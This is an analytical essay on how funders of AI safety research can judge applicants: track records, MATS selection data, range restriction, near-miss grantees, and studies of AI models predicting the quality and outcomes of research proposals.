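Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as expected or better. That is 65% of the 17 grants with a known outcome. The other six, which had little information, received more than a third of the money. The researcher also left out five grants because of conflicts of interest.

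The reviewer thought that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed had performed significantly better. Robert Miles, for example, received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. A colleague who had read the full, private version of the review had a similar impression. He added that having produced something valuable before mattered, rather than seeming prestigious.

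This agrees with everything above, but it is weak evidence. The review doesn't say how many grantees had relevant experience, so suppose 9 of the 17 did, and 7 of those 9 succeeded, compared with 4 of the other 8. Even if experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The split would have to be about 8 of 9 against 3 of 8 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

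Including more grants wouldn't fix every problem with the review. The researcher knew who was experienced when he judged the results, so he could have been subject to the same halo effect as Huber's reviewers. Experienced people may also leave more traces of their work online. When he followed up on some of the grants, a few grantees with little online seemed to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also judged each grant by its own aims, so a modest project that went to plan counted as much as a breakthrough, and the table would look the same even if one grant had produced 99% of the total value.

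The comparison may also understate the value of experience. The fund presumably supported inexperienced people only if something else about them was impressive, such as a very good idea or reference. Rejected applicants with neither don't appear in the table.

The head of the programme that ran the fund welcomed the review and raised the idea of paying $2,000 for similar ones. No one seems to have done a comparable review of the fund's later rounds.

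### How much weight a record deserves

In the physics figures, luck is 4.4 times as variable as Q. With that ratio, the shrinkage formula gives the weights in the middle column below, which are a rough starting point for predicting how many citations a researcher's next paper will get. The weights don't depend on why Q differs between people, as long as the researcher's advantages continue.

An evaluator who wants to judge the researcher's ability should use lower weights. Nobody knows how much of Q is ability, so the last column is based on the assumption that ability accounts for half of Q's variance, and that visibility, location and early luck account for the rest.

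| Papers in the record | Weight for predicting citations | Weight for judging ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Many applicants for AI safety grants have fewer than five papers. About half or more of the estimate for these applicants should come from something other than their record, even under the assumption that gives the record more weight. For an established researcher with 20 papers, the choice of column matters much more than the exact number of papers.

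The right weight for a funder is probably between the two columns. Some of a well-known researcher's advantages also help the funder, since an AI company is more likely to adopt a safety technique if it has heard of the person who invented it. Other advantages only help the researcher collect more grants and citations.

These weights could be too low or too high. All the physicists had lasted 20 years in the field. Ability probably varies more among people applying for their first grant, which would make their records more informative. But some subfields of physics cite more than others, so part of the apparent personal factor reflects choice of topic.

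The best evidence on a CV is finished work of the same kind as the proposed project. A past grant or prize is weaker evidence because it mostly reflects an earlier evaluator's opinion, and a narrow win is almost no evidence that the winner is better than the person who narrowly lost.

The Matthew effect also changes how much difference a grant makes. Suppose a well-known researcher has a 70% chance of getting the money from someone else, and an unknown one has a 20% chance. Funding the well-known researcher adds only 30% of her project's value, while funding the unknown one adds 80%. Her project therefore has to be about 2.7 times as valuable to be the better choice. A physicist whose Q is two standard deviations above average gets 2.5 times as many citations per paper as a typical one, slightly below that threshold. She is also ten times as likely to write a top paper, which is well above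 it, if the funder wants hits and her Q reflects real ability. The 2.7 threshold is probably too high, because when one funder pays for her project, the other can spend its money on something else.

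## Can promising newcomers be picked out?

The weights above give no credit to a newcomer with no finished work, so an evaluator who wants to allow for newcomers needs something else in the application that predicts good research. If nothing does, choosing among them at random would work just as well. The best data on this in AI safety comes from MATS, where mentors rate fellows during the programme and an analyst can compare those ratings with the fellows' applications.

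### What applications predict

A website dated 10 May 2026 makes that comparison in 31 short analyses of internal records from MATS (2026). The site is unsigned, but it probably comes from MATS staff or someone working with them, because the author had anonymised applications and ratings from several cohorts and recommends changes to the autumn 2026 selection. It reads like a working document, and nothing on it shows that MATS endorses the conclusions.

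Mentors scored fellows on skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages these scores and fits a formula that predicts each fellow's average from their application. R² is the share of the variation in these averages that the formula accounts for.

| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² after correction |
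|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.077 | about 0 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.339 | about 0.25 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.264 | about 0.13 |

According to the page's text, the share of variation explained is below 25% in every cohort, but the page's table shows 25% or more in two of the three. The text's figure seems to come from an earlier analysis of cohort 8. It may still be closer to the truth than the table's figures, because a formula with seven random inputs would explain about 12% of the variation among 60 people. The last column corrects for this in the standard way, assuming three to five inputs for cohort 7 and seven to nine for the others. With the corrected figures, the formula would pick the better-rated of two random fellows about 50%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three cohorts, respectively.

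No single input was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Reviewers' scores for research independence looked useful in cohorts 8 and 9, but cohort 7 didn't have them. References helped a little. According to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows in cohort 9 with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the rest. Once the formula included the reviewers' scores, knowing the referee's type didn't improve the prediction.

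The four ratings also give less information than four independent scores would, because a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of their variation. The analyst attributes this to a halo effect.

### Being chosen and doing well

The site has much more data on whom mentors wanted to admit. At the last stage of selection for summer 2026, each mentor or group of mentors ranked the applicants they would take. Many also asked for a test in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction to show their *research taste*, the ability to tell which research is worth doing.

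*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines how well 393 applicants' test scores predicted which of them mentors would rank. The chance that a random applicant ranked by at least one mentor had a higher score than a random unranked applicant (the AUC) was 0.634, with a plausible range of 0.57 to 0.69. Guessing would get 0.5.

MATS's overall application score, which AI models produced from written rubrics, did about as well on the same people, with an AUC of 0.624. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work better than using either alone. Adding the first half of the test to the overall score raised the AUC by about 0.05, but with so little data, that gain is hard to distinguish from no improvement.

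None of this shows that people with good research taste become good researchers. Mentors ranked applicants before any had worked at MATS, and the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when the site appeared. Mentors also apparently saw the test results, so the test may have predicted their choices partly because they relied on it. The evidence for this is that 24 applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI tools scored as well as the top group, but mentors ranked only 3 of them. Mentors also choose people who suit their own projects, so they may not rank an excellent researcher whose speciality doesn't fit.

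Publications come later and depend less on one mentor's opinion. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which fellows published anything after the programme. The analyst tested each formula on the same 21 to 87 people used to fit it, and warns that the figures are probably optimistic. Formulas fitted to random numbers would score very roughly 0.65 to 0.85 on samples this small, so these formulas could be worthless, even though their scores look much better than the taste test's. In both cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' earlier publications, those publications contributed most to the prediction. That finding is more believable, but it doesn't help with applicants who haven't published.

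### How selection hides a useful test

MATS also used a timed coding test, which seems to have been a poor guide to how well admitted fellows would do. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission in cohorts 7, 8 and 9 with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' ratings of the admitted fellows were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. The analyst calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

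A useful test could produce the same pattern. Suppose nine people apply to a programme, one for each combination of coding and research scores from 1 to 3. Each person's later performance equals the sum of the two scores. The programme counts the coding score double and admits the four people with at least 7 points.

| Coding score | Average performance, all nine applicants | Average performance, the four admitted |
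|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | nobody admitted |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Among all applicants, every extra point in coding adds a point of performance. Among the fellows, coding seems to make no difference, because the only person who got in with a 2 in coding also had the top research score. The programme never sees how the other applicants with a 2 would have done. If it concluded that the coding test was useless and chose four people on research scores alone, the fellows' average performance would fall from 5 to 4.75.

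When an organisation selects people on a single score, that score's correlation with performance is weaker among those selected than among all applicants. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) covers the size of the effect. If the correlation is 0.50 among all applicants, it is only 0.23 among the top 10% and 0.21 among the top 5%. In the paper's example, a second measure that was actually a weaker predictor looked like the better one once the organisation selected fewer than about 60% of applicants.

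The shrinkage can be reversed if you know how much selection narrowed the scores. If r is the correlation among the people admitted, and k is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that among those admitted, the correlation among all applicants is

R = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²·k²)

Selecting the top 10% gives a k of about 2.4. If MATS had admitted the top tenth of applicants using only the formula that predicts ratings, the corrected R² of 0.13 in cohort 9 would imply about 0.47 among all applicants. MATS didn't select that way, and Dunbar and Linn warn that an evaluator seldom knows the true basis of selection, so 0.47 is only an illustration. It does show that a formula can predict ratings weakly among fellows and still predict them well among applicants.

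Unlike simple narrowing, compensation can erase or reverse a positive correlation, as in the example with nine applicants. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) simulated 100,000 students whose performance depended equally on a test score and on research experience, with other factors accounting for half of the variation. Programmes admitted the top 23%. When they gave the test twice its proper weight, it had no significant correlation with performance among admitted students, and a negative one in the weaker half. Small concludes that a criterion with a strong correlation among admitted students may be getting too little weight. By the same reasoning, MATS may have given the coding test too much weight, which would be a reason to count it less but not to drop it.

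In MATS's data, how accurate the application score looks depends a lot on which applicants are counted. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the overall score predicts mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants to empirical projects and 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The higher figure is partly circular, because the score decided who reached that stage and mentors mostly couldn't rank anyone else.

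### Doctors who train as scientists

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, *JCI Insight*, 2025), a larger study from medicine, followed 4,659 graduates of American programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers into their careers. College grades, medical-school entrance scores and years spent working before the programme did not predict who finished quickly, who ended up in a research-oriented workplace, or who spent at least half their time on research, even when combined with age, sex and other facts about the applicants.

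Brass and colleagues also had data on 593 students from two medical schools, including the admissions committees' overall scores, which took interviews and references into account. Adding those scores didn't help predict which 70 students would leave without both degrees. Neither the number nor the prestige of students' PhD papers predicted who went on to a research-oriented workplace, although only 255 of these students had finished their training.

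The study included only people who had been admitted, as the researchers acknowledge. But these programmes are much less selective than MATS, admitting about 700 of 1,800 applicants a year, and the graduates' grades ranged from 2.09 to 4.00. On Dunbar and Linn's figures, a correlation of 0.50 among all applicants would still be about 0.31 after selecting the top 40%.

Brass and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.70 because they wanted to know whether the measures could classify individuals. A correlation of 0.31 would still have failed this test, because about 80% of the graduates worked in research-oriented places, and with that split it gives an AUC of only about 0.65. Entrance scores differed on average between graduates in the two kinds of workplace, but the groups overlapped too much for the scores to be useful for judging any one person. The study is therefore good evidence against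 using grades to choose between two plausible applicants, but weaker evidence that grades have no predictive value.

The outcomes also partly reflected graduates' career preferences. A graduate who opens a private practice may be an excellent scientist who prefers treating patients. Whether someone stays in the field is relevant to a fund that wants people to stay in AI safety, but predicting that isn't the same as picking out the best researchers.

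### People who just missed a grant

If selectors can't make fine distinctions between good applicants, the people they narrowly reject should do about as well as those they narrowly accept. Wang, Jones and Wang tested this in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), which studied scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. They compared 561 people who narrowly won a standard research grant, worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the groups didn't differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including past citations and the reputation of their institutions.

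The near misses who stayed in the NIH system did better than the narrow winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers, and both groups published about the same number of papers per person. The Matthew effect would predict the opposite. But a near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points.

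One objection is that the weaker near misses gave up, leaving only the stronger ones to compare. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the winners who had turned out to have the fewest hits and the most papers, until both groups had lost the same share. This favoured the remaining winners as much as possible, but the near misses still had 17% higher odds that a given paper would be a hit. The near misses who stayed also had much the same earlier records as the winners who stayed. Wang and colleagues conclude that failure itself probably improved some people, perhaps by making them work harder.

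Their answer works only if anyone who stayed after losing would also have stayed after winning. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 20 winners apply for another grant, more or less at random, while only the 10 best losers do. Removing the 10 weakest of those winners leaves the better half of a random 20, who will still be weaker on average than the best 10 of 100 losers. The losers then look better even though losing did not improve them.

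*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), the six-funder replication that found a weak Matthew effect, also found the same advantage among near misses overall, but it wasn't consistent across funders. Traag and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that rejected applicants are especially likely to reapply if their work is already well cited. One of the replication's public reviewers thought a single funder, in Austria, was driving the result.

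Whether failure made these people better matters less to an evaluator. Either way, the near misses who carried on were at least as good as the people who had beaten them, so a narrow rejection shouldn't count against an applicant. The two groups also produced a similar total number of hits. If losing the grant removes 12% of people and the rest have a 21% higher hit rate, the two effects roughly cancel.

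MATS sees a similar pattern among returning applicants. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants may have improved, or those who came close last time may be the ones who try again. Inviting them back makes sense in both cases.

### Which allowances survive

The evidence is strongest for screening out clear mismatches. At MATS's last stage, mentors almost never ranked applicants with overall scores in the bottom few deciles, and the analyst recommends a firm cut-off at around the 30th to 40th percentile. Nobody has tested how those applicants would have performed as fellows, so this mostly shows that mentors also reject the applicants who score lowest.

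*Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures each of 791 applicants was above the median on. The measures include the overall score and the taste and coding tests. Mentors ranked 16 of the 24 applicants who were above the median on all five, but also 26 of the 286 who were above it on one or none, partly because half of all applicants never took the taste test. Rejecting those 286 would have removed 36% of the applicants and lost 18% of the people mentors wanted.

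A second selection route can recover some promising newcomers whom the usual route would reject. MATS advanced 14 applicants to the last stage because of their coding scores, and mentors ranked 5 of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the usual way. The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 4% of the time. The result also weighs somewhat against the recommendation to drop the coding test.

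The case for cheap trials rests mainly on how little applications predict. Even in cohort 8, the formula left about two-thirds of the variation in ratings unexplained, and a trial gives an evaluator some of the missing information. But none of these studies shows how well a short trial predicts later research. Whether a trial is worth its cost also depends on how well applicants are screened first. In the earlier small-grant example, even an imperfect trial paid for itself if 15% of the newcomers tested were strong instead of 10%. A screen that rejected a third of applicants without losing any strong ones would raise the share from 10% to 15%. One that rejected 36% of applicants and lost 18% of the strong ones would raise it to only 13%, and the trial would have to be cheaper to pay for itself.

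The formula is least reliable for ranking fellows with similar predicted ratings. Its 62% or 67% success rate applies to two fellows chosen at random, and would be close to 50% for two with nearly equal predicted ratings. Adjusting the weights doesn't help much. In *Are the composite weights right?*, the weights that MATS had chosen by judgement predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.674, and weighting all five parts of the score equally gave 0.675. Weights fitted to the data reached 0.710, but they were tested on the same applicants used to fit them.

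MATS could find out how many promising applicants it rejects by giving a few places to applicants drawn at random from below the cut-off, without telling mentors which ones they were. Six such places per cohort would produce 18 fellows after three cohorts, enough to detect a difference in average ratings of about half a standard deviation, but not a smaller one.

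## Can AI models judge proposals?

MATS already uses AI models to score its applications, and those scores predicted mentors' choices about as well as its research-taste test did. A model can also read every proposal in full, which a person with nine minutes per application can't do. If models judged proposals well, evaluators would need rules of thumb much less.

AI models perform close to chance in some tests of how well they judge proposals and beat experts in others. Much of this difference comes from what each test treats as the right answer. In TASTE, the right answer was a researcher's preference, and the best model matched it 60% of the time. Other tests use reviewers' scores, journals' decisions, citations or experimental results, and only experimental results show whether an idea worked.

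### Reviewers' scores

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can judge if a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness, dropped those with middling scores, and had an AI model rewrite the rest as proposals, leaving out the results. This gave them 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

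With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, their approval rate fell to 36% for sound proposals and 20% for unsound ones. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 20 of them worthwhile. It treats "sound" as meaning "worthwhile", which is generous because a sound experiment can still be pointless.

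| Check | Worthwhile proposals passed | Others passed | Share worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 18 | 725 | 2.5% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 7 | 195 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 15 | 347 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 13 | 272 | 4.6% |
| Invented check from the earlier example | 16 | 294 | 5.2% |

The best combinations of model and prompt come fairly close to the invented check, but a funder couldn't have guessed which ones they were. She would first have to try several models and prompts on old applications.

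Under the ordinary prompt, a rejection is more informative than an approval. The average model rejected 26% of unsound proposals and 8% of sound ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that a proposal is unsound by about three, while an approval multiplies the odds that it is sound by only 1.2. Models also detect glaring errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

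ICLR's reviewers had seen the results, so they may have marked down plans that looked fine in advance. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the ICLR labels about 80% of the time. This is much higher than the usual agreement between reviewers, probably because the test left out borderline papers.

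The newest models in this test date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

### Journals and citations

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether models could predict the quality tier of the journal that published an article. The researchers turned recent articles from eight fields into short pitches, without methods or results, and asked models to place each in one of four tiers. In management, 11 leading models were right 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 42% of the time, excluding ties. Four models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on thousands of earlier pitches labelled with their tiers were right 55% to 59% of the time.

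A newer general model didn't help. GPT-5.5, tested in May 2026, averaged 31% across the eight fields.

Part of the problem was that ordinary models tend not to give low marks. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the bottom tier. When three of them compared pitches in pairs, they picked the one from the better journal 74% to 79% of the time. So an evaluator should probably ask a model to compare proposals instead of scoring them one at a time. Comparison won't always be enough, since TASTE also used pairs, though its proposals were probably much more alike.

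The success of the fine-tuned models is harder to interpret. Good articles sometimes appear in weak journals, so a journal's tier is an imperfect measure of an article's quality. Journals also publish more on some topics than others, so a model trained on thousands of labelled pitches could learn which topics go with which tier without learning anything about quality. Gong and colleagues argue that the models didn't rely on such shortcuts, because they scored close to chance before fine-tuning. But a model can't use a link between topics and tiers until it has been trained on examples labelled by tier. Models trained on management also averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, as one would expect if they had mostly learned what management journals tend to publish.

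Even if the models did learn what journals value, a funder looking for long shots might not want to use them. Gong and colleagues warn that such models may inherit journals' bias towards incremental work.

Models have been no better at predicting citations. In an informal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared descriptions of 38 papers on training models to reason, and all were about equally bad at predicting which would gather citations fastest. Those models are about a year old. Every paper already had at least 20 citations, so the test left out rarely cited papers, which might have been easier to spot.

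### Experimental results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict which of two ideas from the same paper worked better, for example which of two methods for getting round an AI system's safeguards succeeded more often. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right, compared with about 51% without fine-tuning.

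That 51% is better than it looks, because each model saw every pair twice, in both orders, and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, while one with consistent but uninformed preferences would score 50%.

Wen and colleagues also report that their system beat human experts "by a large margin". On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right and a majority vote of five experts got 22. If two judges were equally good and made mistakes independently, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. The experts' score is still discouraging, because guessing at random would have got about as many right.

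Published ideas are also an easy test, because papers usually report that the new method won, so a system can score well by always picking it. The team checked for this and found that the system did about as well when the older idea was better. They then had the system predict whether each of 33 unpublished ideas would beat an existing method. Researchers had already carried out these ideas, spending about 100 hours on each. The system got 21 right, but if 21 of the ideas had failed, always predicting failure would have done just as well.

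Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results with a far smaller model. The model scored 77% after fine-tuning on pairs from public leaderboards in language processing, against 61% for GPT-5. On other kinds of AI research, the best version scored 49% and GPT-5 46%, so most of the advantage disappeared outside its training field. This matters for AI safety, which has few finished projects to train on and whose topics keep changing.

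Late-2026 models judge proposals quite well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to small machine learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the new scores.

| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction of change correct |
|---|---|---|
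| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

If predictions and results follow bell curves, running the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from running the best one. But the team had asked that half of the ideas sound sensible while making the score worse, which spread the results out and made them easier to predict. If the results of real proposals were half as spread out and the model's errors stayed the same size, its R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.19, and its top pick would achieve about 44% of that gain instead of 70%.

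Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates big changes, because when the real change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any forecaster who applies shrinkage would show this pattern. An evaluator sees the prediction first and needs to know what result to expect from it. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 unit, the real gain averaged about 0.8, so its predictions need a further discount of about a fifth.

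### Predicting a result and knowing what it is worth

Models seem better at predicting whether a project will succeed than at judging how much success would be worth. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, seven new papers on language processing. The models proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, estimated the probability that each would reach a target set in advance, and ranked the experiments in each batch of five by how much they deserved pursuing. Other AI systems then attempted every experiment, whatever its rank.

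The forecasts were useful. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the base rate. The rankings were less useful. A model's first choice was the most valuable experiment in its batch 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment it had written down first would have done about as well, and that was usually an obvious next step. When models ranked experiments from the written descriptions alone, their top choices were original less often than random picks would have been, so a funder worried about reviewers who mark down novelty can't assume that a model will correct for it.

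AI models also decided which experiments were valuable, so Kanke's study can't show whether human experts would have agreed with the rankings.

Models may be more useful once a project has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol looked at groups of AI training runs after they had used a fifth of the budget and chose which run in each group to continue. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, its choices came very close to the best final result and used 34% to 43% less computing than continuing all the current leaders. They didn't help in later stages of training. A funder could try something similar by making a small first grant and asking a model to assess the early results instead of the plan.

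AI models are improving quickly at related skills. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing a model needs to match an expert's score on a fixed research problem when the model designs the experiments itself. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. But the models work on a problem someone else has chosen and can learn from each result before designing the next experiment, while a funder judging a proposal has neither advantage.

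### Forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals

FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, used it to publish forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding at the end of July 2026. A company employee wrote the post and disclosed the affiliation.

The author wanted to forecast impact but thought it was too hard to measure, so the tool forecast whether anyone would rely on the work. Specifically, it forecast whether the project's output would lead a named outsider to take an action requiring real commitment, documented in public records, by the end of 2028. For the campaign group ControlAI, a sitting member of a parliament had to sign its public statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, a leading AI company or a government safety institute had to document using those tools in an official evaluation. Passing citations and social media posts didn't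 count.

The tool made three forecasts for each project, assuming the donor gave none, some or all of the money. A single forecast would have been misleading, because a donor's decision to give is a sign that the project looked good. The forecast for no donation also accounted for the possibility that other donors would step in.

For one journalism project, the tool estimated the chance that two official government proceedings would cite its work. The estimate was 78% with no donation, 79% with $50,000 and 81% with $171,000. The full donation therefore adds three percentage points, at $57,000 per point. A donor who looked only at the 81% would think this an excellent grant.

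Such small differences are almost impossible to check. Nobody can observe the same project both with and without the grant, and it would take about 700 finished projects to tell a true success rate of 78% from one of 81%. The individual forecasts are easier to test. The tool made them before anyone knew which projects would get funded, so they will cover rejected projects too.

The author admits several other limits. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal but never contacted the applicants. It may have given too little weight to warning signs that hardly change the forecast but should matter to a donor. Some projects didn't suit the question, so the author left them out. The outcomes also differ in importance and difficulty (a signature from one politician is much easier to get than a place in an official evaluation), so the size of the increase doesn't show which project is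 best. Even good conceptual research would probably do badly on this question, because few outsiders will stake anything on it by 2028.

### When applicants use AI too

A well-written proposal used to show that the applicant could think clearly and had put in effort. Suppose 80% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones once wrote polished proposals. A polished proposal then multiplied the odds that the applicant was strong by 2.7. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 85%, a polished proposal multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Working code has become weaker evidence for the same reason.

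AI reviewers may favour proposals written by AI. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared research proposals by AI models with those by human experts. Human reviewers gave both about 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals 4.47 on average and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5's scores had nearly the same gap. A funder who screened with either model would favour applicants who had used AI to write their proposals. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models prefer their own ideas, but all the ideas in their test came from AI models, so it couldn't have detected a preference for AI ideas over human ones.

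The human reviewers scored AI-written proposals lowest on feasibility, noting unrealistic timelines and too much planned work. Comparing the plan with the time and people available is still worthwhile, even when the writing is no longer a useful sign of a proposal's quality.

AI also makes weak applications easier to produce. If a fund gets 100 applications, 10 of them strong, and AI adds another 100 weak ones, the share of strong applications falls from 10% to 5% and each application gets half the reading time. One experienced grant evaluator runs applications through Pangram, which detects AI-written text, discards incomplete ones, and quickly checks that each applicant is a real person with a plausible professional profile. A detector saves time, but it can't distinguish a lazy applicant from a good researcher who wanted help with her English.

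Fellowships have a similar problem with take-home tests. MATS found that people who had misused AI tools scored well on its research-taste test. A live conversation is harder to fake because an evaluator can ask why the applicant dropped an obvious alternative, or what result would make her abandon the project. References and a small first grant also still work, though they take more time or money.

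Some funders use AI to handle large numbers of proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish foundation La Caixa uses models to score proposals, then has two experts briefly check the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if both experts also judge it weak.

La Caixa's rule protects good proposals if the model and the two experts make different mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20% of good proposals and each expert would wrongly dismiss 30% of good proposals. If the errors are independent, the funder loses only 1.8% of its good proposals at this stage. If all three misjudge the same unfamiliar ideas, it could lose up to 20%, and those may include the long shots it most wants to fund.

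FAR.AI's nomination-only programme keeps out mass-produced applications, though it wasn't designed to. It also keeps out newcomers whom no nominator knows.
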